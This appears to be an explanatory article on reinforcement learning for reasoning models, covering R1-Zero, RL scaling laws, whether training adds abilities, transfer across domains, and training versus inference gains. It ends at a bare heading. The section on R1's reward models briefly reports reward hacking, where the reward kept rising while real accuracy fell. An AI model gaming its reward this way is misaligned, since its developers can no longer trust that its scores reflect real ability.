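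But R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include those answers on purpose. It also says that the pretraining data let the base model produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning then picked out and strengthened the good ones. A separate dispute is whether reinforcement learning can add abilities that the base model lacks.

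R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1 more usable, DeepSeek first trained it on several thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples, and rewarded the model for keeping to one language. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, barely above R1-Zero, which already had most of R1's ability in mathematics. R1 improved far more on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, rising from the 80th to the 96th percentile of human participants. On GPQA Diamond, the score fell from 75.8% to 71.5%.

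R1 also needed to handle tasks that a program cannot grade, such as writing. For these, DeepSeek used reward models trained on preferences, but only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps. With longer training, R1 began to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. In one experiment, the reward kept rising while accuracy on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek also avoided trained reward models for mathematics and code because of reward hacking.

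Training R1-Zero took 512 Nvidia H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is $202,000, excluding pre-training and earlier experiments with a smaller model. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning at 3.75% of pre-training compute, which implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours for pre-training. Because the share was so small, reinforcement learning compute had a lot of room to grow. The same researchers report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much of it for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

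### A curve with a ceiling

A developer planning to spend ten times as much on reinforcement learning would like to know what it will achieve. For pre-training, developers can run small experiments and extrapolate from them with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate performance to compute. Khatri and colleagues looked for a similar formula for reinforcement learning. The curve they chose is a sigmoid, which is shaped like a stretched S when compute is on a logarithmic axis:

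R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R(C) is the share of attempts that are correct on problems kept out of training. R₀ is the starting value of R(C), and A is the ceiling it approaches as compute grows, so A − R₀ is the total gain available. C_mid is the compute needed for half of that gain. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises around this midpoint.

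| Compute | Share of total gain if B = 1 | Share of total gain if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 × C_mid | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 × C_mid | 9% | 1% |
| C_mid | 50% | 50% |
| 10 × C_mid | 91% | 99% |
| 100 × C_mid | 99% | 99.99% |

With B = 1, the model goes from 9% to 91% of its total gain as compute rises from a tenth of C_mid to ten times C_mid. Each of the two tenfold increases in that range adds 41 percentage points, but the next adds only 8. A model can therefore improve quickly for a long time and then level off, even when nothing has gone wrong. In some of Khatri and colleagues' longer runs, B was close to 2, which makes this change more abrupt.

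The formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. Changing either one produces a different curve, so improvement from one commercial model to the next need not follow a single sigmoid.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. These are newer than DeepSeek's H800s, so the two studies' GPU-hours are not directly comparable. Most experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the researchers measured the model's accuracy on another 1,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each.

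The researchers who developed the ScaleRL training recipe first tested individual design choices in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, with longer runs for changes that proved stable. They combined the best choices into ScaleRL, then reversed one at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours to see whether that choice still mattered. Finally, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with ScaleRL for 100,000 GPU-hours. A sigmoid curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half, and accuracy levelled off near 65%.

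The predicted eventual accuracy depended heavily on the type of curve. Pre-training studies usually fit power laws, but a power law fitted to the same half of the run predicted 100%. Leaving out more of the early results lowered that prediction to 74%. The sigmoid predicted 64.5% in both cases.

### What raises the ceiling

Some changes raised the estimated ceiling A, while others mainly helped the model approach it sooner. Correcting numerical precision was one of the most effective. In large training runs, some chips generate answers with fast software while others update the parameters with different software, and the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Algorithms like GRPO depend on the ratio between such probabilities, so even tiny errors can disrupt training. Calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs raised A from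 0.52 to 0.61. Repeated runs of ScaleRL differed by at most about 0.02, so chance is unlikely to explain the change.

Replacing the formula that turns advantages into parameter updates also raised the ceiling by a large margin. So did raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, which slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. Larger batches had the same effect, so a developer who judged them by a short run would have chosen the wrong batch size. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, reached a much higher ceiling and used a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to overtake the 8-billion-parameter model.

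Most of the other choices mainly affected speed. Sending new parameters to the chips that write answers as soon as the parameters were ready kept the chips busy, so the model reached about the same ceiling with less compute. How the algorithm averages over answers and the order in which it presents problems also affected speed more than the final score.

The distinction between speed and ceiling is less clear than it looks in the formula. Many estimates of the ceiling, A, are extrapolations from fairly short runs, not scores that the model reached. The effect of a change also depends on the rest of the recipe. The 8-billion-parameter model did almost as well when the precision fix was removed from the complete ScaleRL recipe, although Llama 4 Scout still benefited from the fix. A plateau in one training run may therefore come from a flaw in the recipe rather than a limit of the model or of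 reinforcement learning in general.

### Straight lines and how far they reach

A simpler formula, the log-linear law, has no ceiling and gives a straight line on a logarithmic axis:

R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C / C_ref),

where b sets the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the score equals R₀. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, note that Meta described the training of its Muse Spark model this way. Accuracy cannot rise past 100%, but the formula could still hold over the range that a developer cares about. The middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight, so data from that part cannot show which formula is right.

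Cheng and colleagues tested both formulas in October 2026. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, once on mathematics problems and once on a mixture of mathematics and programming. They fitted the formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice as much compute in total. Both formulas fitted the early results almost perfectly.

After step 200, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run began to level off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its average score and the sigmoid predicted it better. Predictions were reliable for mathematics benchmarks but much less so for programming and planning. Khatri and colleagues had measured accuracy on problems from the same collection as their training problems, which is an easier test for a scaling law.

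Cheng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why both formulas work over short ranges. They treat solving a problem as choosing a strategy and then carrying it out, and assume that training mainly makes valid strategies more likely. Both formulas then approximate the resulting curve. In their calculations, the error stays below 1% over increases of up to 30 percentage points in the probability of choosing a valid strategy. This supports short extrapolations but cannot show where the curve will plateau.

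*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) extrapolated much further, but with small networks that play the video games Starpilot and Craftax. The Google DeepMind study, also published in October 2026, converted scores into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, by comparing how well different networks did on the same game levels. Each tenfold increase in compute raised Elo by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, so a network with ten times the compute should get the better score on about 80% of levels.

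They fitted the lines to runs of up to 10^17 arithmetic operations and tested them at 10 and 100 times that amount. At 10 times, the predicted rating was slightly too high for Starpilot and slightly too low for Craftax. At 100 times, it was about 80 points too high for both, equivalent to an error of 11 percentage points in the win rate. Both trends may have begun to bend, but two results are not enough to tell.

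A straight line in Elo does not contradict a sigmoid in accuracy. Elo has no upper limit, while a win rate cannot exceed 100%. By the definition of Elo, if a network's rating rises by d points with each tenfold increase in compute, its win rate against a fixed opponent is

1 / (1 + (C₀ / C)^(d/400)),

where C₀ is the compute at which the two are equally strong. This is Khatri and colleagues' formula with R₀ = 0, A = 1 and B = d/400, or about 0.6 for these games. The same steady improvement can look like a straight line or a plateau, depending on the measure.

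| Study | Task | Formula | Compute tested, compared with the fitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | Mathematics | Sigmoid | 2 times |
| Khatri and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout | Mathematics | Sigmoid | 2.8 times |
| Cheng and colleagues | Mathematics, with and without programming | Both | Nearly 2 times |
| Zheng and colleagues | Two video games | Log-linear in Elo | 10 and 100 times |

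None of these tests on language models covers a tenfold increase in compute, although laboratories have made increases that large from one model to the next. The video game results show that longer extrapolation is possible in some settings, but Zheng and colleagues doubt that one law applies to every task. In the game Craftax, a smaller network temporarily overtook a larger one as compute increased. They suspect that the networks had switched from fighting enemies to looking for the entrance to a dungeon, which earned more reward, and that replacing one skill with the other required less capacity than learning both.

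### How much a reward can teach

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that an hour of this kind of training provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as an hour of pre-training. This is because pre-training gives the model something to learn from at every token, while in reinforcement learning the model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it learns whether its final answer was right.

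The unit of information here is the bit, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model solves a problem with probability p, learning whether an attempt succeeded provides on average

−p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.81 bits when it is 25% and 0.08 bits when it is 1%. It is zero when p is 0 or 100%, which is another way to see why the model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves.

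Over R1-Zero's whole reinforcement learning run, the correctness checks on its 5.3 million answers provided at most 5.3 million bits of information, or less than 0.7 megabytes. By comparison, DeepSeek had pre-trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

If the loss of efficiency were constant, training would need more compute but wouldn't scale worse. If every bit took 10,000 times as much compute, for example, C_mid would be 10,000 times larger, but A and B would stay the same. On a logarithmic axis, the curve would move to the right and keep its shape. But the loss changes during training. As R1-Zero's answers grew longer, each reward covered more tokens, so the information per token fell further.

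A better reply is that some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information in a web page concerns names, phrasing and other details that don't help a model solve equations. A reward carries very little information, but all of it concerns whether the solution worked. R1-Zero is good evidence for this view, since its score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with less than a megabyte of such feedback. A Hacker News commenter, bogtog, adds that a single reward slightly adjusts many small decisions within an answer. Adjusting the same decisions across thousands of problems might teach habits that apply widely. bogtog offers no experimental evidence, but the description fits how GRPO works.

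Ord's calculation is still useful for judging what reinforcement learning can do alone. A few million bits are enough to make a model use some of its existing methods more often, but far too few to teach it the mathematics behind those methods. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data behind such estimates thin. The information argument alone cannot establish that ratio, because it measures how many bits a model receives, not how much each bit improves its answers.

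## Whether training adds abilities, and whether they carry over to other domains

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose fivefold during reinforcement learning. The model may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it before, or it may have learned to solve reliably what it used to solve once in a hundred attempts. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, its gains will run out unless developers also improve the pre-trained model. How concentrated the gains are also depends on whether a model trained on mathematics gets better at anything else.

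### What counts as a new ability

Under the strict definition in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), reinforcement learning expands a model's abilities if the trained model solves a problem that the base model (the version before this training) could not solve with any number of attempts. If both can solve it but the trained model does so more often, training has only improved efficiency.

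Almost no ability could meet the first definition if it were taken literally, because a language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability and would write any correct solution by chance with enough attempts. Researchers therefore choose a budget, often between 128 and 1,024 attempts, and compare the two models' coverage within it. A problem that the base model solves once in a million attempts counts as unsolved. If training raises that rate to one in ten, coverage rises, and it hardly matters in practice whether the ability is new or was extremely rare before.

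### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that training only improves efficiency. The paper compares Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained by GRPO on mathematics problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Tests on programming and on mathematics problems with images gave similar results.

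Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection, Omni-MATH.

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss of coverage came later. Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems kept rising and reached 42.5%. Much of the later training therefore seems to have helped only with problems the model had already seen.

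The trained models also solved few problems that their base models had missed. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, another trained model solved one that its base model had missed, but failed on four that the base model had solved.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' coverage on AIME, where answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. After removing easily guessed problems, they found six clear cases that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. In five of them, at least one solution used valid reasoning. Six problems is a small sample, but the programming results are harder to explain by guessing because a guess almost never passes a full set of unit tests.

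GRPO could explain the pattern, because it can only strengthen solutions the model already sometimes finds. Making one approach more likely also makes others less likely, including some that a few problems require. Yue and colleagues tried to restore the lost variety by sampling more randomly from the trained model, but its coverage still fell short of the base model's.

Small models can learn to solve more problems if they get the right examples. DeepSeek used distillation to make a 7-billion-parameter model, training it to imitate the answers of a stronger model, R1. Its coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once, was well above its base model's at every number of attempts. The base model therefore had room to learn more mathematics, but reinforcement learning lacked correct solutions to the hardest problems.

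### Longer training and rarer successes

*ProRL*, by Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025), reported the opposite result after much longer training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming and logic puzzles for about 3,000 steps, and found that it solved problems its base model could not. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the clearest gains were on puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions, where the base model did poorly. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that coverage kept growing on some difficult programming tasks but levelled off on others.

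In mathematics, an independent test found little sign of such growth. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) started from 53,682 problems and kept 181 that at least one of a large group of small open models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. ProRL's model did poorly on them even with 1,024 attempts. However, the selection had already removed every problem that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved within 16 attempts. ProRL's model, a fifth of that size, might fail on the remaining problems even if training had taught it to solve many easier ones.

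The usual benchmarks have the opposite problem of leaving little room for coverage to grow. Yue and colleagues' base model already solved 96.2% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, so a trained model could have solved at most 19 problems that the base model hadn't. Such a benchmark can reveal losses in coverage much more easily than gains.

Experiments on tasks that the base model almost never solves have produced larger gains. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed every problem in a family of synthetic programming tasks, even with 128 attempts at each. After several stages of reinforcement learning on 742 similar tasks, it could solve all 100 test tasks. This is strong evidence that training can teach a model to do something it practically could not do before, though only within one narrow family of tasks.

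*Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests when this should be possible. In its synthetic experiments, rewarding just the final outcome improved a model only if the model already produced some complete solutions; knowing every individual step was not enough. When the researchers first taught a model to combine the steps, it began to produce complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains.

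Another way to find rare solutions is to sample more answers per problem during training. A group of 16 answers usually misses a solution that the model finds 1% of the time, but a group of 512 almost always includes it. *BroRL* (2025) compared these two group sizes, starting from the point where ProRL's training had levelled off. With 16 answers, the average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 61.69 to 62.02. With 512, it reached 62.85 within 134 training steps. The larger group therefore got past the plateau, but by little more than a point, and an average score does not show whether coverage grew.

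The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that models first concentrate on solutions they already favour, which can reduce coverage, and explore more widely only after prolonged training. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19, so the engineer cancelled a planned longer run. If the two-stage account is right, that run might have reversed the result.

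### The choice among strategies

Cheng and colleagues found that the same short training raised coverage in some cases and lowered it in others. They trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, then sampled 1,024 answers to each test problem. The table gives percentage scores before and after training.

| Benchmark | Qwen, 1 attempt | Qwen, 1,024 attempts | Gemma, 1 attempt | Gemma, 1,024 attempts |
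|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

They also tested GPQA Diamond, but coverage means little there because the questions are multiple choice. Qwen's base model solved 36.7% of them with one attempt each and 100% with 1,024, but random guessing would almost certainly also reach 100% with that many attempts.

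In mathematics, coverage fell in five of the six comparisons, but the falls are too small to show much. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen failed to solve two problems after training that its base model had solved, one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. On the 2025 AIME, it solved two that its base model had not, one of them only once. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has about a 36% chance of failing all 1,024, so another set of samples could easily change the result. Cheng and colleagues found neither change statistically significant.

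The rise in coverage on BoxNet is harder to attribute to chance. BoxNet is a planning task in which the model must move coloured boxes to their targets, and neither model saw it during training. After training, Gemma solved all 16 problems its base model had solved and 14 more. In one of the 14, the blue box had to pass through a neighbouring square first. The base model failed in all 1,024 attempts, while the trained model succeeded in 749. Yet Gemma's single-attempt accuracy on BoxNet fell, because it became less reliable on the 16 problems it could already solve. The gains in coverage came after only 200 training steps, so broader coverage does not always require prolonged training.

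Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 answers per question each time. A language model described the strategy in each answer and grouped answers that used the same one. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. One programming question asked for the smallest difference between two numbers at least a certain distance apart in a list. The base model used binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list to find a value, in eight of its 16 answers, while the trained model used it in all 16. The count included strategies that did not work, so part of the decline may be an improvement.

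12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This does not prove that those strategies were new to the model. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, 16 answers will miss it about 44% of the time (0.95^16). A second set of 16 answers from the base model would also include some strategies missing from the first. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, the strategy that appeared after training was binary search, which the base model had already used on another question.

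They explain these results with the same theory that they applied to the scaling laws, in which training shifts the model's choice among a fixed set of strategies. The new preferences carry over to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. In the limiting case, only the strategies with the most support from training survive, and they keep their original proportions. If S is the set of survivors and M the set of strategies that work on a new problem, the chance of picking one that works becomes

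P(S and M) / P(S),

where P is the base model's probability of choosing a strategy in that set.

Suppose the base model uses strategy A for 90% of its answers to one kind of problem, B for 9.9% and C for 0.1%. If training eliminates only A, B's share rises to 99% and C's to 1%. On a problem that only C can solve, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rises from about 10% to 63%. On a problem that only A can solve, that chance falls to zero. Coverage can therefore rise or fall without the model learning a new strategy.

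Such a loss can be severe. Qwen's base model solved one CodeContests problem, about sums of differences, in 375 of 1,024 attempts, including one with an efficient program that sorted the numbers first. The version trained on mathematics plus 5,000 programming problems never solved it because all its programs were too slow. Across CodeContests, this version gained 12 problems and lost 22, although its single-attempt accuracy rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

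The theory shows that a change in preferences is enough to produce both patterns. It does not rule out that training can add strategies, because it assumes a fixed set of strategies from the start.

### From mathematics to other tasks

The BoxNet result is also an example of transfer, since the models had trained only on mathematics. Earlier work had suggested that such transfer was common, but *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 20 open reasoning models and found that many had improved at mathematics but not in other domains. The training method predicted transfer better than the model's size or type did. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning (imitating written solutions) often lost some.

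Huan and colleagues then tested both methods on Qwen3-14B-Base with about 47,000 mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 29.7% to 40.6%, and on GPQA Diamond from 42.6% to 57.7%. The model also did slightly better at following instructions. Cheng and colleagues later used the same model and problems from the same collection, but their results were more mixed.

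| Benchmark | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
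| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a text) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

Cheng and colleagues tested 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14, although a few of the changes were under one point. Differences between the models may explain part of this disagreement. Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions before the experiment, while Qwen had only been pre-trained. Gemma also gained 2.5 points on the 2024 AIME, compared with 18.8 for Qwen, so it had less improvement to transfer.

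Some of Qwen's apparent transfer is probably the model learning to answer in the expected format. The same base model scored 10.7% on ACPBench in one study and 54.3% in the other, while the two trained models scored almost the same. Most of the gap between the base scores must come from the prompt or the scoring, so the 55-point rise that Huan and colleagues measured cannot all be better planning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this interpretation, since short training in its experiments mostly improved formatting and longer training added only a modest gain in reasoning.

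ACPBench alone has a large effect on Huan and colleagues' main measure, the Transferability Index, which divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics. The rise from 10.7% to 65.4% on ACPBench is a relative gain of over 500%, which far outweighs the gains on the other three reasoning benchmarks outside mathematics. The published index for all four benchmarks is about 80%. With Cheng and colleagues' starting score for ACPBench, it would be about 14%, so transfer to other kinds of reasoning would still be positive but much weaker.

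Training can also lower scores by changing the form of a model's answers. In one test, Qwen had to request facts about axolotls from an outside tool. The base model made a single correct request. The trained model made the same request, but then made up further exchanges with the tool and repeated its requests, so its answer was marked wrong. Other errors were factual. On a HaluEval question, the trained model accepted the claim that one magazine was founded before another, although the supplied text supported the opposite.

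Both studies found that supervised fine-tuning did more damage. Cheng and colleagues' Gemma model got worse on all 14 outside benchmarks after imitating mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model, and their Qwen model got worse on ten. Some scores fell to zero, even on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test on which guessing would get about half the answers right. The models must have stopped giving answers in a form the test could accept, and may still have had the underlying knowledge.

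Imitation's one large advantage in Cheng and colleagues' experiment was on the 2024 AIME, where it raised Qwen's score to 63.0%, compared with 33.1% for reinforcement learning. It also did better on GPQA Diamond. In Huan and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning did slightly better on the AIME, so neither method is always better for mathematics.

The side effects probably differ because reinforcement learning strengthens successful strategies the model already uses, while fine-tuning pushes it towards the particular solutions in the examples. Huan and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the model's choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did, even in tasks unrelated to mathematics. When asked to write a resignation email, their fine-tuned model inserted words such as "wait" and "alternatively", as if it were checking a calculation. A student model that resembles its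 teacher has less to change, which may be why Qwen lost less than Gemma from copying another Qwen model.

### What this implies for the pace of progress

Even if training only makes existing abilities reliable, progress can be fast for a while. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the trained model solved 28% of new problems in one attempt, while the base model solved 69% at least once in 256 attempts. Training could therefore raise the one-attempt score by more than 40 percentage points before reaching the base model's 69%. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the trained Qwen model solved about as many 2024 AIME problems in one attempt as the base model did in four attempts with a perfect verifier. But trained models tend to write longer answers, so this comparison does not control for compute.

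Greater reliability can also make longer tasks possible. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a ten-step task about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task about 60% of the time. On a 50-step task, the same improvement raises the chance of success from about 1 in 70,000 to 8%, which would look like a new ability in any test of coverage. These figures assume errors are independent and the model cannot correct them, but they show why better reliability could produce a sudden rise in success on long tasks.

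The two views differ more about future progress. If base models set the limit, reinforcement learning gives a large but temporary boost, and further progress depends on better pre-training or on examples from stronger models. If training can keep turning extremely rare successes into common ones, developers can keep making progress by finding suitable tasks and running more attempts. The evidence favours a mixture of the two views, in which training mostly improves reliability on familiar mathematics but can greatly extend what a model does on tasks where success was rare and the training rewards the right strategies.

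The results on transfer suggest that gains will be largest where developers train directly. In Cheng and colleagues' transfer tests, mathematics training alone raised Qwen's single-attempt score on CodeContests from 21.0% to 23.6%, and adding just 5,000 programming problems raised it to 30.2%. In fields without a reliable way to check answers, developers may have to depend on transfer from other fields, which is weaker and less predictable.

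This evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly trained for a few hundred steps on problems with a single final answer. Frontier developers train much larger models on a wider range of tasks, including ones that require using tools over many steps. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limits they found. A stronger base model also solves more problems at least occasionally, so reinforcement learning has more successes to reinforce.

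The mechanism may still be the same in frontier models, since any algorithm that learns from its own successes has to find some first. But the limits of small models are a poor guide to what a frontier model can solve. On 41 of the problems in *MATH-Beyond*, all 11 small base models failed in 1,024 attempts each. OpenAI's o4-mini or GPT-5 Mini had already answered every one of those problems correctly within two attempts.

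## How much of the gain comes from training and how much from longer answers

A reasoning model does better than its predecessor partly because of its training and partly because it writes more before it answers. The developer pays for training once, but longer answers add to the cost of every use. According to Ord, the reinforcement learning behind the earliest reasoning models raised the total cost of training by about 1%, while the best results took about 30 times as much inference compute. A company that had been spending $100 million each on training and inference would pay $1 million more for training and, if every answer became 30 times as expensive, $2.9 billion more for inference.

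Some of that extra cost may be temporary. In a LessWrong comment, Tom Cunningham, a co-author of METR's work on the cost of AI agents, pointed out that many problems recur. A company can store the solution or train its next model on it, instead of paying for the same reasoning again.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, expresses the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more pre-training compute the older kind of model would have needed to reach the same score.

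Ho and Berg start with a family of ordinary models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit a sigmoid curve to their benchmark scores and training compute. They then take a reasoning model and the ordinary model it probably came from, and read off the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score. Dividing that by the ordinary model's actual compute gives

compute-equivalent gain = C* / C₀,

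where C₀ is the ordinary model's compute and C* is the compute needed to match the reasoning model. If an ordinary model scores 50% and the curve reaches 75% at eight times its compute, a reasoning model that scores 75% has a gain of 8.

On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on the hardest level of MATH and on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cannot. Their estimates of the gain ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Since the reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones, nearly all of the gain came from a change of method.

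At least on these benchmarks, a tenfold gain is plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. But the gain varies widely between benchmarks. With a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models.

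The fitted curve is also a weak point because it is based on compute alone. Newer models in a family have better training methods as well as more compute, so the curve makes compute look more effective than it is. An ordinary model would need more compute to catch up than the curve implies, and the true gain would be larger. Ho and Berg had too few models to fit a curve for other families.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is especially useful for separating the effects of training and longer answers because users can turn its long reasoning, which Anthropic calls extended thinking, on or off. Ho and Berg attributed the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking to training, and the further improvement with thinking to longer answers. The two gains were roughly equal. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so if a tenfold gain is split equally, each part is a factor of about 3.2.

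### The same models at equal length

Toby Ord used the same data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) but reached a different answer. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote and drew a straight line through them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score was only slightly below this line. Ord attributed this vertical gap to training, because it compares the two models at the same output length, and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer output.

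| Benchmark | Training at equal length (points) | Longer output (points) | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The model needed up to 30 times as many tokens to gain those 28 points on MATH, and more than 10 times as many to gain 15 points on GPQA Diamond.

The two accounts differ mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, even with thinking switched off, were two to three times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Ho and Berg mentioned that output length affected their estimates, but their split still attributes the benefit of these longer answers to training. On mock AIME, Ord's line rises by about 30 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, so doubling the length adds about 9 points and tripling it adds about 14. Both are well above the 4 points that training added at equal length.

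The estimates also use different units, since Ord divided up percentage points while Ho and Berg divided up a multiple of compute. A percentage point doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of compute, because scores on a sigmoid change slowly near 0% and 100%. A rise from 8% to 12% can therefore take as much extra compute as a much larger rise in the middle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 8% on mock AIME, and Ord acknowledges that a straight line is unrealistic there. When he tried sigmoids instead, training still contributed substantially less than longer output.

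One way to check Ord's conclusion is to convert the scores to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which rise steadily with the logarithm of compute if the curve is a standard sigmoid from 0% to 100%. Epoch AI lists scores of 57% and 91% for the two Claude models on MATH, 55% and 79% on GPQA Diamond, and 8% and 58% on mock AIME. With these scores and Ord's estimates of the training effect, longer output accounts for about 88%, 67% and 84% of the gains in log odds, so his conclusion still holds.

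If the extra length of ordinary answers counts as training, training's share in the same calculation rises to between 40% and 51% on mock AIME, close to the even split, but only to between 25% and 33% on MATH. The disagreement is thus mostly about how to classify longer answers, which the model learns to write in training but which cost money on every use. Ord's classification is better for estimating those costs.

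### Why the percentages are hard to interpret

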